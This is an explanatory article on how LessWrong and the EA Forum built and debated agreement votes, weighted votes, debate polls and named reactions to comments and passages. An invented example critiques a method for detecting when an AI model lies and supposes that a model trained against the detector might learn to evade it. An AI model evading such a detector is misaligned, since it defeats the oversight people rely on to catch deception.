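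Other users reacted in the opposite way. One said they would be pleased to have high karma and low agreement, since it would mean they were adding a perspective people valued. In a later discussion, another user said they tended to delete comments that got heavy karma downvotes, which they took as a social rejection, but left up comments that got heavy disagreement. If many people behave like this, moving disagreement from the karma vote to the agreement vote keeps some unpopular objections on the page. Several people also didn't want a low agreement score on a comment to affect the author's overall standing. One insisted that the site should never total a user's agreement votes, because that would encourage people to say only uncontroversial things.

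### Whether the karma vote includes agreement

The team's instructions don't support the ten-voter example's implication that the seven readers misuse the system when they all downvote a comment they disagree with. The team labelled the karma vote "overall" in the first trial, and the announcement kept the vote's usual meaning, that the voter wants to see more or less of something. A reader can want to see less of a comment partly because they think it is wrong.

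In the 2023 conversation with the developer, a user realized they had misread the word "overall" because they were so sure the main vote was supposed to exclude agreement. They had still kept letting agreement influence their main votes, and they suggested renaming the scale "important". The developer confirmed that "overall" was meant to cover everything. At launch, a commenter had complained that the explanatory text for the karma buttons, "like" and "dislike", was vague, and wanted it to mention seeing more or less of such comments. A reply that seemed to come from the team preferred "approve" and "disapprove".

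So the team created a separate vote for agreement without asking people to remove agreement from the first one. This is practical because readers can keep voting as they always have, and anyone who finds the distinction tiresome can ignore it. But it helps critics only if readers who disagree with them keep that disagreement out of the first vote more than the instructions require. One user, who voted according to whether they wanted to encourage a kind of comment, admitted that this usually meant upvoting when they agreed.

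### Predictions and later judgements

At launch, one user expected readers to use the agreement vote "a ton, reliably, forever", while Duncan suspected that most would drift back to using only the karma vote. Another user said they would be extremely surprised if karma and agreement did not move together on most comments, and offered to bet on it. They expected exceptions only in a few situations, such as a very well-argued comment for an unpopular view, a true but banal remark, or a post that had caused a social conflict. A supporter of the change guessed that at least 70 per cent of users liked it and had not bothered to say so, which would make the complaints in the thread unrepresentative.

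Later comments support parts of several predictions. People evidently kept using the agreement vote, and one user returned to the thread to call it a really great addition in retrospect. A reader who came to LessWrong mainly for AI safety discussions said they liked the feature but were frustrated that people did not always upvote comments for their content and effort and record agreement separately. They were still pleased that the vote worked as well as it did.

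In 2023 the developer also gave a mixed verdict, saying that the agreement vote had helped to distinguish groupthink a little but had not isolated it. The developer thought people's natural impulse was still to strong-upvote things that appealed to their own side. The developer had once imagined a design, which the team had not built, where the biggest and most satisfying button had no effect on long-term karma and a smaller, duller button was for comments that showed good reasoning. Another idea was to make people who cast a strong upvote choose a reason, such as having learned something from the comment or simply agreeing with it.

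A commenter on *The Perils of Popularity* likewise thought the two scales helped a little, but not enough when many voters had a stake in the argument. The commenter pointed out that judges withdraw from cases when they have a conflict of interest, even though they have spent years learning to be neutral. LessWrong users have no such training, decide in a few minutes, and can see how others have already voted. Many readers of a criticism of a well-known alignment organisation may have a stake in it, because they work there or know people who do.

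All of these judgements rest on personal impressions. The LessWrong team does not seem to have published any comparison of voting or commenting before and after the change. At launch, one user asked what observations would count for or against the system. Another user, in *In a world where we have reacts*, was disturbed that so few people treated changes like this as questions to settle by experiment, and wanted the team to make a change, record how commenting behaviour differed, and then decide whether to keep it.

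Such a study would have been easier before June 2022. During the trials, the team could choose which threads had the second vote, so it could have compared similar threads with and without it. That became impossible once every new thread had the vote. Comparing older comments with newer ones can still show whether fewer objections now end up with negative karma, but the older comments have no agreement scores, so nobody can tell which of their downvotes came from disagreement. The prediction that karma and agreement would usually move together is easier to test, because the site displays both scores. *Overall karma vs agreement karma* examined the two on the Effective Altruism Forum, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent for LessWrong.

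### Proposals to sort by agreement

Agreement scores do not affect the order of comments, but some users wanted to use them to find good criticism. One asked for a way to search the whole site for comments with high karma and strong disagreement. The user argued that karma usually rises with agreement, so a comment with high karma may only repeat what readers already think. Readers who upvote a comment they disagree with have probably learned something from it or found its arguments underrated. The user cared more about discovering new arguments than about learning which conclusions other people trusted.

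Their formula multiplied a comment's karma by its level of disagreement. In the first row of the table above, a comment with 8 karma and a disagreement of 4 scores 8 × 4 = 32. When all seven opponents downvote it, its karma is −4, so it scores −4 × 4 = −16 and falls to the bottom. The formula also needs a rule that karma must be positive. Otherwise, a comment with −8 karma and an agreement score of +4, which is a disagreement of −4, would also score 32, and the search would mix valuable dissent with remarks that readers found true but rude or useless.

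When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for an example of a comment that had changed the proposer's mind despite strong disagreement, the proposer named comments by Matthew Barnett and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The proposer mildly disagreed with Barnett's comment and strongly disagreed with Christiano's, but found both very helpful. This shows that one reader valued such comments, but the proposer gave no scores for them, so it is unclear whether the formula would have found them. A comment can also get high karma and strong disagreement from two separate groups, if one group upvotes it because they like it and the other disagrees without casting a karma vote. In that case, nobody may have learned anything from a view they rejected.

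Other proposals were meant to identify comments that appeal to people who normally disagree. *Experiment changing minds vs preaching to the choir* had already argued for a voting system that rewards writers for persuading the other side. In a later discussion of how people felt about LessWrong, a user suggested sorting users into "thought groups" by their agreement votes and giving more weight to comments that were popular across the groups. Others compared this with Community Notes, Twitter's system for choosing which user-written notes to display under a post.

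Community Notes predicts how each user will rate each note by adding up four quantities:

predicted rating = general mood + user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

General mood is how favourably people rate notes overall, and friendliness is how favourably a particular user rates them. Polarity is where a user or note falls along the main line of division, which the software works out from the ratings. The software looks for the values that best fit the ratings people gave. The polarity term accounts for support from only one side, so a note's helpfulness reflects the remaining approval. Twitter displays a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.4.

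To see the effect on a forum in a simplified case, suppose readers rate a comment 1 if they found it helpful and 0 if they did not. The general mood is 0.5, every reader has a friendliness of zero, and readers belong to two camps with polarities of +1 and −1. Ninety readers from the first camp rate a comment 1, and ten from the second rate it 0. A helpfulness of 0 and a polarity of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Ten readers from each camp rate a second comment 1, which fits a helpfulness of 0.5 and a polarity of 0. If the site subtracted unfavourable ratings from favourable ones, the first comment would score 80 and the second 20. If it ranked comments by helpfulness, the second would come first, and only the second would pass Twitter's threshold.

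Under such a system, an objection to a research programme would do well if it persuaded some of the programme's supporters. If they all rejected it, it would do badly, even if it were correct and many outsiders found it convincing. One person in the discussion expressed interest in features of this kind, and another said that many people were already thinking about them. Outsiders could not build such a feature on their own, because only the voter and the site's administrators can see how an individual voted.

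## The same vote on the Effective Altruism Forum

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good, and they often count risks from AI among the most pressing problems. For several years the EA Forum and LessWrong used the same code, with different settings and separate development teams. The EA Forum adopted the same agreement vote as LessWrong in September 2022, about two months after LessWrong did.

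The EA Forum is the closest thing to a second trial of agreement voting. It used the same buttons, the same weighting and the same rule that agreement affects neither karma nor ranking, but its discussions covered a broader range of subjects. The trial was not independent, because the sites share some users and an author can publish the same post on both. Someone on the EA Forum compared karma and agreement scores across many comments.

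### An unfinished test

The day after LessWrong's announcement, david_reinstein (2022) asked in *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?* whether the EA Forum should copy the feature. The user Khorton was tired of getting downvotes for giving useful information that supported an unpopular argument. Konstantin Pilz thought agreement votes would help critical posts most, because he might want more people to read such a post even if he disagreed with its conclusion.

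Others doubted that the two votes would differ much. Patricio expected to cast practically the same vote on both more than 95 per cent of the time, and asked how information could be useful if it supported a conclusion that readers rejected. Guy Raveh argued that people can't reliably separate agreement from appreciation, so a second vote would only hide their bias. Rob Bensinger replied that just prompting people to ask two questions should help a little. He also thought that people with unpopular views would be more generous to their opponents if those opponents upvoted them, and that even a small improvement would be worth having.

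JP Addison, a member of the forum's team, said the team would try the vote on posts with many comments. The team planned to ask authors to turn the vote on for discussions under their own posts, but this went very slowly. By September, after seeing the results on LessWrong and in its own trial threads, the team felt it was wasting a great tool. It enabled the vote on all new comment threads, intending to keep it but review the decision in October.

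The team therefore relied heavily on how well the feature seemed to be working on LessWrong, where the evidence was also mostly impressions. A completed opt-in test would have been imperfect, since authors who volunteer for a new voting system may attract unusually patient commenters. But it would have let the team compare similar threads with and without the vote, which LessWrong had not done either.

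At launch, one user still could not imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and wanting more people to see it. Another user replied that this comment was a good example, because they disagreed with it but thought it made a sensible case. The first user enjoyed the irony but said their two votes on a comment would nearly always match, because they downvoted comments that promoted bad ideas and strongly downvoted those that promoted dangerous ones.

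### How closely the two scores moved together

*Overall karma vs agreement karma*, a user analysis from the vote's first year, compared each comment's karma with its agreement score. It found that the two were strongly related, and comments with high karma usually had high agreement too. Its author warned that there were not yet many comments to study.

The author was more interested in the exceptions. After being shown a comment that readers had strongly agreed with and strongly downvoted, they looked for others like it, but concluded that they had already seen the best one. They sorted the outliers into roughly four kinds, presumably the four combinations of unusually high or low karma with unusually high or low agreement. They had hoped that the comments in one group would be bad enough to be entertaining, but found them just bad. They gave Guy Raveh an honourable mention for seeing no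 point in the agreement vote, a view that other users had voted to disagree with. The author recorded the scores at the time because links from the analysis would bring new voters to the comments.

These exceptions show that readers sometimes used the two votes differently, as with Duncan's +8 and −9 on LessWrong. We can't tell from them how often a critic benefited, because a search for the most extreme scores will find striking cases even if the votes match on almost every other comment.

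One commenter noticed that the comments with the most agreement were all defences against questions or criticism, mostly of effective altruism's leaders or their actions. The commenter thought this might be a healthy sign of solidarity, but was sorry that none of these comments concerned the movement's central ideas. Another pointed out that most of the extreme scores, positive and negative, came from threads about heated controversies, where many people voted.

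If readers habitually agree with whoever defends the leadership, a critic can expect a poor agreement score however good the criticism is. But a list of the highest totals is weak evidence of such a habit, because it favours the busiest threads and leaves out critical comments that did well in smaller ones. In a dispute over the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator within the movement, one user observed that the institute's leading critic had consistently received high karma and agreement, even for comments that suggested bad faith.

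### Three explanations of the relation

In the comments on the analysis, one user offered two reasons why karma and agreement might rise together. Readers may unconsciously overrate comments they agree with. Or readers may tend to agree with true comments, and these may tend to be more useful, so the two scores would be related even if everyone voted fairly. A second user thought the number of readers mattered most, because a comment that more people see gets more votes of both kinds. The first user replied that this probably reduced to the other two explanations.

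Karma and agreement scores can rise together even when voters are unbiased and truth and usefulness are unrelated. Suppose a fifth of the people who read any comment upvote it and a tenth mark agreement, and neither choice depends on the other or on what the comment says. A comment with 50 readers gets 10 karma and an agreement score of 5, and a comment with 500 readers gets 100 and 50. On a graph, the comments fall along a straight line because both scores grow with the number of readers.

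But readership can't explain everything. If an unpopular but valued comment gets 10 karma and −5 agreement from 50 readers, ten times as many readers would give it 100 and −50, which moves it further from the line. Readership produces a positive relation only if most comments already get positive scores on both scales. Its effect on karma may also be smaller than this example suggests. In an October 2022 thread, the LessWrong developer Habryka said that he votes to move a score towards the level he thinks is right, and would downvote a post at 200 if he thought it deserved 150. If many people vote this way, extra readers stop adding karma once a comment has about as much as they think it deserves.

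The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Explanation | Scores divided by number of voters | Upvotes on a single comment |
|---|---|---|
| Readers favour what they agree with | Still rise together | More common among readers who agree |
| True comments are also useful | Still rise together | Equally common among readers who agree and disagree |
| Widely read comments collect more of both votes | No clear relation | Equally common among readers who agree and disagree |

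Outsiders could have run the first test, because the forum showed how many people had voted on each scale. Dividing by the number of voters would show whether the relation was mostly due to traffic, though it would not remove the effect of vote weights.

The second test requires individual votes, which only the forum's administrators can see. Suppose that 60 people agree with a comment and 40 disagree. If 48 of the 60 and 32 of the 40 upvote it, the share is 80 per cent in both groups, and agreement has made no difference to karma. If only 10 of the 40 upvote it, their share is 25 per cent, and agreement evidently matters. Even that gap would not prove bias, because some of the 40 may have spotted an error that the others missed, which is a good reason to think a comment less useful.

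To separate bias from good judgement, a study would need a measure of usefulness that does not come from the same voters. For posts, *Improving Karma* compared karma with the votes they later received in the forum's Decade Review, a retrospective on older writing. It found a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no linear relation. More than half of the entries in the review were not among the top 371 articles by karma. The review was an imperfect standard, since voters had a lot to read and several influential works were missing from it. For comments, reviewers could judge months later which ones had caught a mistake or changed a decision. If comments with more agreement still had more karma per voter than equally useful comments with less, that would suggest bias.

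In a small trial on the forum, asking readers two clearly different questions did not produce noticeably different answers. In October 2022, Young (2022) asked readers of *What is the most pressing feature to add to the forum?* to upvote suggestions that the community ought to want and to use the agreement vote for what they wanted personally. He soon gave up because the two scores were "basically entirely correlated", and he asked people to use the agreement vote for a suggestion's reasoning instead. A request for a dark mode is neither true nor false, so the link between truth and usefulness can hardly explain this result. Traffic might explain it, or people might often think a community needs what they would like for themselves.

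The relation does not show that people misused the karma vote, since the user who downvoted bad ideas did so on purpose. But the effect on a critic is much the same as if the votes were biased. In a comment on *Forum karma overrates some posts*, someone who pushed back against a popular view asked people who disagreed not to downvote them too strongly.

### The dispute over strong agreement votes

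The forum at first weighted agreement votes by karma, as LessWrong did, so a few users with high karma could produce a large score. A commenter on the analysis asked how many people had produced the very high agreement scores for the defences of leaders. In reply, another user agreed that the most committed members are more likely to defend the movement, and thought this might partly explain the high scores.

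One reply illustrated the problem with ordinary votes worth 2 points and strong votes worth 6. A total of 30 points could then come from five people casting strong votes, eleven people casting two strong votes and nine ordinary ones, or fifteen people casting ordinary votes. The writer suggested that no more than half of a comment's upvotes should count as strong, or that each strong vote should deduct a point from the voter's karma. Someone objected that a fixed deduction would mean nothing to established users and would discourage newcomers, whose votes already counted for less.

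Another user proposed a simpler test for agreement votes only, in which every vote would count as plus or minus one, with no strong votes. In the example, the scores would then be 5, 11 and 15. The only person who objected had thought the proposal applied to karma, and withdrew the objection after learning that it didn't.

That distinction matters because the main defence of weighting concerns karma. In a later discussion, someone who seems to have been a moderator said that weighted votes made moderation sustainable, since experienced users could quickly push poor material down the page. Agreement votes don't do this. Weighting them may still be reasonable if people with high karma are better judges of what is true, but then readers need to know that the score measures weighted opinion, not the number of people who agree.

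In the dispute over the Happier Lives Institute, the user JWS complained that people with powerful votes were casting strong votes on the thread without explaining themselves. Someone replied, asking the forum to display ordinary and strong votes separately. They said that, in the institute's position, they would take a broad consensus behind a negative statement far more seriously than the same score from a small group casting strong votes on comment after comment. Someone apparently from the forum's team answered that displaying the breakdown could reveal who had voted, especially in a thread with few participants, and that the forum's new reactions had no strong votes anyway.

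The forum added those reactions around August 2023. It merged the agreement vote with them on new posts and removed the option to agree or disagree strongly, which was the main change in the plus-or-minus-one proposal. Agreement and disagreement stayed anonymous, but the other reactions showed the reader's name. Readers could still cast strong karma votes, so a small group could still move a critical comment up or down the page.

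From then on, the vote differed slightly between the two sites. They diverged again that autumn, when *Forum update* (Hasselblad and Etherington, 2023) announced that EA Forum readers could react to posts as well as comments, including to agree or disagree. Someone who posts a long critique on the EA Forum can therefore learn whether readers accept its conclusion, while a LessWrong author has to infer this from karma or the comments.

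The original request thread included other ideas for making the numbers clearer. Owen Cotton-Barratt preferred a percentage, and Stefan Schubert pointed out that 75 per cent agreement means more from forty voters than from four. Cotton-Barratt then suggested adding five imaginary votes on each side, which would prevent a handful of early voters from producing an extreme result. With three real votes for and one against, the display would be (3 + 5) ÷ (4 + 10), or about 57 per cent. With thirty for and ten against, it would be 35 ÷ 50, or 70 per cent. Cotton-Barratt worried that a controversial comment would then look much like one with hardly any votes, because both would be near 50 per cent.

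### Debate polls

These changes don't show an author which claim readers reject. Soon after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the votes on a comment by Geoffrey Miller puzzled a user. Miller had suggested encouraging Jeff Bezos to give to causes other than climate change, which he thought was far from neglected. The comment had an agreement score of only 2 from seven votes, and the user suspected that voters no longer understood the movement's basic ideas. Another user replied that someone might disagree because approaching billionaires uninvited is naive. The first user accepted that the example didn't support the suspicion.

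Debate polls avoid this ambiguity by asking about one statement. The forum's team first ran them on banners during themed "debate weeks", and in April 2025 it let all users put polls in their own posts. Tremlett (2025), a member of the team, explains in *Using the EA Forum's Poll Feature* that a poll has a single axis with a label at each end. After a reader votes, the forum prompts them to explain their vote in a comment. The comment shows how strongly they voted and whether they have since changed their mind.

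This design also addresses the fear that people who can disagree with a click won't write a reply. Tremlett found the prompt surprisingly effective at getting people to comment, a view the team had formed during its own debate weeks. *DIY debate week*, which announced the wider release, presented it partly as a test of whether votes would still lead to conversation when anyone could make a poll. The evidence is the team's impression, and people who vote in a poll may be more willing to write than those who click a button in passing.

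Polls give whoever chooses the statement more control over what readers vote on. A critic who writes a post can poll readers on its most important claim. In 2022, david_reinstein had similarly suggested that authors specify what the agreement vote was about. A critic who comments on someone else's post still depends on the agreement vote. Young had wanted polls in comments too, with up to eight possible answers.

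### The new codebase of 2026

The EA Forum and LessWrong have since stopped sharing code. In *EA Forum Update*, Etherington (2026) reported on 29 June that the old code was slow to change and expensive to run, and that CEA had less than one full-time engineer for the forum. LessWrong had rebuilt its version the year before with the help of very large AI-generated changes. The EA Forum's team chose to write new code and move the site to it one page at a time. The home page and the post page moved first, and Etherington expected the rest to take another 12 to 18 months.

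The agreement vote appears to have remained after the move. Etherington announced no change to it, and said that any large change the team had not announced was probably a mistake. On the same day, the user akash listed "agree-votes" among the features that set the forum apart from ordinary discussion software. Over the next five weeks, users reported missing navigation buttons, tags they couldn't remove and a sorting preference that had no effect, but nobody in the thread reported that the agreement vote was missing.

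## Reactions to comments and to single passages

In 2023, the LessWrong team added reactions, which are labelled icons with the reader's name attached. A reaction can show a critic which claim a reader rejects and hint at why, whereas a disagreement vote shows neither.

### The first proposal

The idea had been around for about four years. *FB/Discord Style Reacts*, a proposal whose author seems to have worked on the site, existed by June 2019, and a November 2021 post about improving karma linked to it. The proposal compared three existing models. Facebook offers a handful of reactions that everyone understands. Discord, a chat service, offers almost unlimited reactions, a few of which become common. Slashdot, a technology news site, lets people who have just voted click a button to explain their vote. The author liked Discord's model best but expected any of the three to be an improvement.

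The author agreed that an unexplained downvote is unpleasant, but doubted that making voters give reasons would help. Explaining a vote takes effort, and the voter may then have to defend the explanation, so many people would probably stop giving feedback. Choosing a ready-made label would take less work. The author suggested labels for comments that seemed confused, mean-spirited, or wrong in a way that LessWrong had already discussed at length. One difficulty was that such labels would be less clear than "love" and "sad", which everybody understands, and a button marked "Oversimplified" would leave out detail from the criticism it stood for.

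The author had mixed feelings about showing names. People build alliances when they publicly like each other's comments, and LessWrong had reason not to encourage that. But people developing a complicated idea also need to know who understands it and who disputes it. The author's best guess was that votes should stay anonymous and reactions should show names, and the team later adopted this design.

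One opponent predicted that reactions would make the site more toxic, especially if they showed who had reacted, but was very unsure how large the effect would be. This person avoided reactions on social media, partly so that nobody could read anything into their failure to react, and had never used them on work chat because they could just type. Someone replied that reactions are like the small signs of gratitude, confusion and annoyance that people give each other in person, which can be stressful but are mostly useful. The person who replied also considered limiting reactions to users with enough karma.

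Another commenter thought anonymous labels would be worse than anonymous downvotes because a label like "unclear" is harder to ignore. The author wants to know which point was unclear and has nobody to ask. Someone replied that readers might highlight part of a comment and react only to that part, which is roughly how inline reactions work.

### The trials of 2023

In May 2023 the team opened an experimental thread in which readers could react to whole comments. The developer who introduced it said the team might extend, change or scrap the feature. By choosing the labels, the team explicitly stated what it thought readers should care about in a comment, and the developer hoped this would influence how people wrote.

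The developer also thought LessWrong could feel unfriendly because readers who agree with something mostly upvote it silently, while those who disagree are more likely to comment. In the developer's view, this makes authors think their work was received worse than it was, so reactions were partly meant to make support more visible. The developer also expected authors to prefer a specific complaint to a negative score with no replies, but admitted that this could be mistaken.

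*Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts, though still just experimenting* describes the later stages of the rollout in a series of updates. In late May, authors could turn on reactions for comments under their own posts. The team also looked for other suitable posts and asked their authors for permission. It then turned reactions on by default for half of new posts, and soon afterwards for all of them.

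Adding reactions to only half of new posts could have provided a comparison, which the agreement vote never had. A user had suggested choosing that half at random and comparing how much people wrote under posts with and without reactions, to see whether icons were replacing prose. The team replied that it would not keep such a big change without a lot of testing. But it decided that it needed data faster, and that there were so few new posts and comments that it probably wouldn't get a large enough sample for an interesting comparison. Once every new post had reactions, there was no comparison group.

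The first draft of inline reactions followed within days. At first it worked only under a single post, and by 6 June 2023 the site was advertising it in the title of its monthly open thread.

### How a reader marks a passage

In the first version, a reader reacted to a passage by moving the pointer over some text in a comment, clicking a button that appeared to the right, and picking an icon. The icon then appeared at the foot of the comment with a dotted outline, and the passage gained a dotted underline. Pointing at the icon turned the passage bright green. The underline was visible only while the pointer was over the comment, so people could read without it. Some users had warned that marks within an author's text would distract them.

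Other readers can add their names to an existing reaction. They could also vote against a reaction to a whole comment, with what the team called an antireaction. Neither affects karma, but both show the reader's name. If a label has at least as many antireactions as reactions, the site hides its icon until a reader points at the list of reactions. The first inline reactions had no antireactions, because these were much harder to design for single passages.

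The rule for hiding icons can work against a lone critic. If one reader correctly marks a comment "Wrong" and a friend of its author votes against the mark, the count is one against one and the icon disappears from normal view. The rule also protects authors from silly or malicious reactions, which is why the team adopted it. One user objected that voting against a reaction doesn't state the opposite view. In this user's view, someone who votes against "Concrete" hasn't called the comment vague and has only tried to suppress another reader's opinion. The user wanted pairs of opposite labels, with the site showing both.

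The inline version was also easy to misread. In *Rana Dexsin's Shortform*, Dexsin knew that both kinds of reaction existed but had taken the dotted outline for decoration. A critic who makes this mistake will read an objection to one sentence as an objection to the whole comment. The reply conceded that the interface "isn't amazing" and that the team should make it more obvious. Another user found that in a very long comment the underlined passage and the icons at the bottom did not fit on the screen together, so the user could see that someone had reacted to a sentence but not how.

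Readers can mark passages in comments and probably now in posts too, although the first version did not allow it in posts. The evidence for posts is a passing remark under *LW Reacts pack for Discord/Slack/etc*, a post that offers the icons for use on chat services. Someone there explains that readers can see all the reactions by highlighting "any text" and clicking the emoji button, without limiting this to comments.

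### The labels

The team has changed the list of reactions several times. One overhaul added 18 and removed 11. The site's own list, *LessWrong Reacts*, had 63 in November 2025. Many express thanks, amusement or approval. Nine let readers state how likely they think a claim is, from less than 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. A developer added these nine mainly for use on single passages. The table groups the labels most useful for criticism by what a reader can do with them, and includes some that the team has dropped or renamed.

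| What the reader does | Labels on the 2025 list | Earlier labels no longer on it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes a fact | "Disagree", "Less than 1% likely", "10% likely" | "I checked, it's False", "Wrong", "I'd bet this is false" |
| Disputes an inference or its importance | "Weak Argument", "Not a crux" | "Locally invalid" |
| Asks for an example or clarification | "Examples?", "Why? / Citation?", "I don't understand" | "Elaborate" |
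| Claims that the comment misses its target | "Misunderstands position?", "Missed the point", "Seems Offtopic?" | "Strawman" |
| Objects to the tone | "Too Combative?", "Too Sneering?" | "Too Harsh" |
| Closes the exchange | "Already addressed", "Bowing Out" | "Not planning to respond" |

A "crux" is a claim on which someone's other beliefs depend. A reader who marks a claim "Not a crux" may accept it, but would not change their mind about anything else if it turned out to be false. This reaction can help a critic who has argued at length against a point that the other side does not rely on. "Thumbs Down" expresses a vague dislike, so it adds little to a downvote except the reader's name.

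According to the list's maintainer, people often used the removed labels simply to disagree. "I'd bet this is false" was supposed to lead to actual bets but almost never did, and people mostly used it to disagree more emphatically. "Locally invalid" meant that one step of an argument did not follow, even if the conclusion was right, but the maintainer thought people too often used it for ordinary disagreement. The maintainer also thought that most arguments on the site are about the strength of evidence, so readers usually complain about weak evidence rather than logical mistakes.

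A user who wanted "Locally invalid" back pointed out that it marked a self-contained error, and that a faulty step is sometimes not an argument at all. Losing the label matters more for technical criticism than for most other discussion. For example, neither "Weak Argument" nor "Disagree" describes a wrong sign in the fourth line of a proof well. The maintainer was willing to restore the label, or find a better one, if people started using "Weak Argument" for ordinary disagreement.

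### One false claim among three

An invented comment shows what marking a passage adds. Suppose a researcher posts a method for detecting when an AI model is lying, and a critic replies with three claims:

1. The researcher tested the method on only two models.
2. The paper does not report how often the method flags honest answers.
3. A model trained against the detector might learn to evade it.

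The first is true and the third is reasonable, but the second is false because the figure is in an appendix. A reader who knows about the appendix can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the critic learns | What the critic still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Downvote | Someone wants to see less of this | Who it was, and whether they dispute any claim |
| Disagreement vote | Someone disagrees with something in the comment | Who, which claim and why |
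| "Disagree" on the whole comment | A named reader disagrees with something in it | Which claim and why |
| "Disagree" on the second claim | A named reader rejects that claim | Why |
| Written reply | A named reader has found the figure in the appendix | Very little, since the critic can look it up |

With the first three responses, the critic may well look for the fault in the third claim, which is the most speculative, and never recheck the second. If someone reacts to the second claim, the critic can go back to the paper, find the appendix, correct the mistake and keep the other two objections. Other readers can also see that somebody disputes one claim without concluding that the whole comment is unreliable.

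The critic can't infer that the reader accepts the unmarked claims, since the reader may have had no opinion on them or may have stopped reading. A mark also doesn't help much if the reader is wrong. Suppose the reader objects to a claim because of a figure in the appendix, but the figure belongs to a different method. Anyone who checks the appendix can point out the confusion if the reader has explained the objection in a reply, but nobody else can know from an icon that the objection rests on the appendix.

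### The demand for claim-by-claim disagreement

The case for marking passages is stronger for long posts than for short comments, because a post may contain dozens of claims and LessWrong posts have no agreement vote. In 2023 a group published a long critique of the AI company Conjecture that covered its research quality, among other things. A few hours later, by the authors' estimate, the post had about 30 karma from eight votes but no substantial comments.

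The user mishka thought it was unfair to Conjecture that the critique had received so many upvotes without discussion. Mishka had read the company's response, which the critique included, and would have sided with the company if forced to choose. The critique questioned Conjecture's research, but mishka considered one piece of it, a theory that treats language models as simulators, the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. Mishka also disliked that the critique framed the matter as a personal conflict within a small community, but did not downvote it.

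The authors suggested several reasons for the upvotes. Some voters might already have agreed with them, and a few may have reviewed the post before publication. Others might have supported criticism in general but rejected particular points, or wanted the post to get more attention so they could see what other people thought. The score did not show which of these reasons voters had.

The authors also said they would love readers to be able to agree or disagree with specific claims in a post. They expected some of their points to be much more controversial than others, and they offered to link to separate comments, one for each claim, if someone wanted to write them. A user had tried the same workaround when the agreement vote launched. Here the critics were asking for more precise disagreement with their own work. They could have learned which of their criticisms informed readers rejected,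 and Conjecture could have pointed to those criticisms without disputing the total score.

### "I checked, it's False"

This label caused the most trouble. According to the description beside it, readers should use it when they have looked up sources, run a test or checked the equations. One user who received it compared it to a frowning face stamped on the comment with a false air of authority, and said a reply would have been much more useful.

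Another user had watched people use the label for some time and guessed that at least a third of them meant only that they disagreed. The user often saw it on statements of opinion, or on claims that nobody could check without an expensive or unethical experiment. Even where checking was possible, the user often doubted that it had happened. The one-third figure is an estimate from memory, but the user's main argument does not depend on it. Someone who has checked a claim has done work that other people could use and correct, and an icon hides that work. If their calculation contains an error or their source is bad, nobody can find out.

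People also complained that they could not answer a reaction. One participant in the trials concluded that labels should only describe a reader's own response, because an author can't dispute that a reader found something hard to follow but may well want to dispute a label that calls it wrong. Someone replied that "seems false" is an important part of a person's response to a claim, and that the word "seems" makes the label a description of that response. As a workaround, authors can reply to their own comment and mention the reader by name, which sends the reader a notification. The user who gave the one-third estimate expected hardly anyone to bother doing this.

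*LW Reacts pack for Discord/Slack/etc* renamed several labels so that they described the person reacting, for example "Difficult For Me To Parse" in place of "Difficult To Parse". The pack's author predicted that negative reactions would then hurt less and authors would learn more from them. The maintainer of the list liked that example but had little room for longer names, and noted that "Too Combative?" already ends in a question mark to show uncertainty. The maintainer would not soften "Nitpick", arguing that whether a point is trivial depends mostly on the discussion and not on the reader. The pack's author accepted this but thought "Missed the point" and "Weak Argument" were worse, because people often use those words in anger.

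By November 2025, the list of reactions no longer included "I checked, it's False" or "Wrong". A reader who wants to dispute a fact with a reaction now has to choose "Disagree" or a low probability, and neither implies that anyone has checked the fact.

### Leaving the conversation

One user found the reactions "Not planning to respond" and "I already addressed this" passive-aggressive, because answering several careful paragraphs with an icon is like texting back "ok". The user argued that authors should assume good faith in anyone who writes at length, and that if such a critic has overlooked a point in the original post, they have probably misunderstood it or not seen why it was relevant.

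Several people who had written for the public disagreed. One said that some commenters write at length without having read carefully, and that a long comment often escapes downvotes because few people finish it. The team member who had written the labels thought it unreasonable to expect an author to put a lot of effort into answering a critic who had put in little. Another participant thought an icon was a perfectly acceptable way to end an exchange in which each side has written pages, since nobody in a face-to-face conversation has to keep preparing answers indefinitely.

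The label for not responding existed because the user Wei Dai, among others, disliked it when people simply left conversations. A critic who gets no answer can't tell whether the researcher is still thinking, has not seen the objection, or has dismissed it. A named reaction at least shows that the researcher has seen the objection and won't reply. It also has a downside for the researcher, because onlookers may suspect that someone who leaves just after a strong objection had no answer to it.

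The team later replaced the label with "Bowing Out". The maintainer compared this to leaving a dinner party, where a guest says goodbye without announcing that the evening is no longer worth their time. "Already addressed" remains on the list. One user had suggested letting the author select the passage containing the earlier answer, which would have shown the critic where to look.

### Counting icons and counting people

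A reader can attach several different reactions to one comment. If three people each leave a positive reaction and a fourth leaves three different negative ones, the icons make the comment look evenly contested, although three of the four readers liked it. To see how many people are on each side, a reader has to hover over each icon and read the names.

One reply considered this a minor problem because the comment's karma would still show what most people thought. Another pointed out that readers can vote against unfair reactions. In this example, one supporter could hide all three negative icons by voting against each of them. Someone else suggested using colour to distinguish positive reactions from negative ones, and showing an icon once for each person who chose it. Repeated icons would show more clearly how many people had chosen each reaction, but not that one person had chosen several.

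The person who raised the problem did not want to limit each reader to one reaction, since a reader may have both praise and criticism. The case for allowing several reactions is stronger when readers can mark single passages. In the invented comment about the lie detector, a reader might sensibly mark the first claim "Important" and the second "Disagree".

### Names and junior critics

Suppose a doctoral student notices an error in a post by someone who might later hire them. On LessWrong the student can cast a disagreement vote anonymously, but the author won't learn what the error is. A reaction could identify the sentence, but it would also show the student's username. Because the more precise ways of objecting show usernames, a student who wants to use them and remain hard to identify needs a pseudonym that colleagues don't recognise.

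Nobody seems to have measured how many people a lack of anonymity deters. On the EA Forum, a user responding to *Feedback requested EA Forum reactions* recalled that some people feared professional harm from things they had said there in good faith. The user argued that, whether or not these fears were justified, removing anonymity would make the reported level of support for a post or comment less accurate. The user wanted to keep some anonymous way to disagree that was separate from karma, and the EA Forum kept one.

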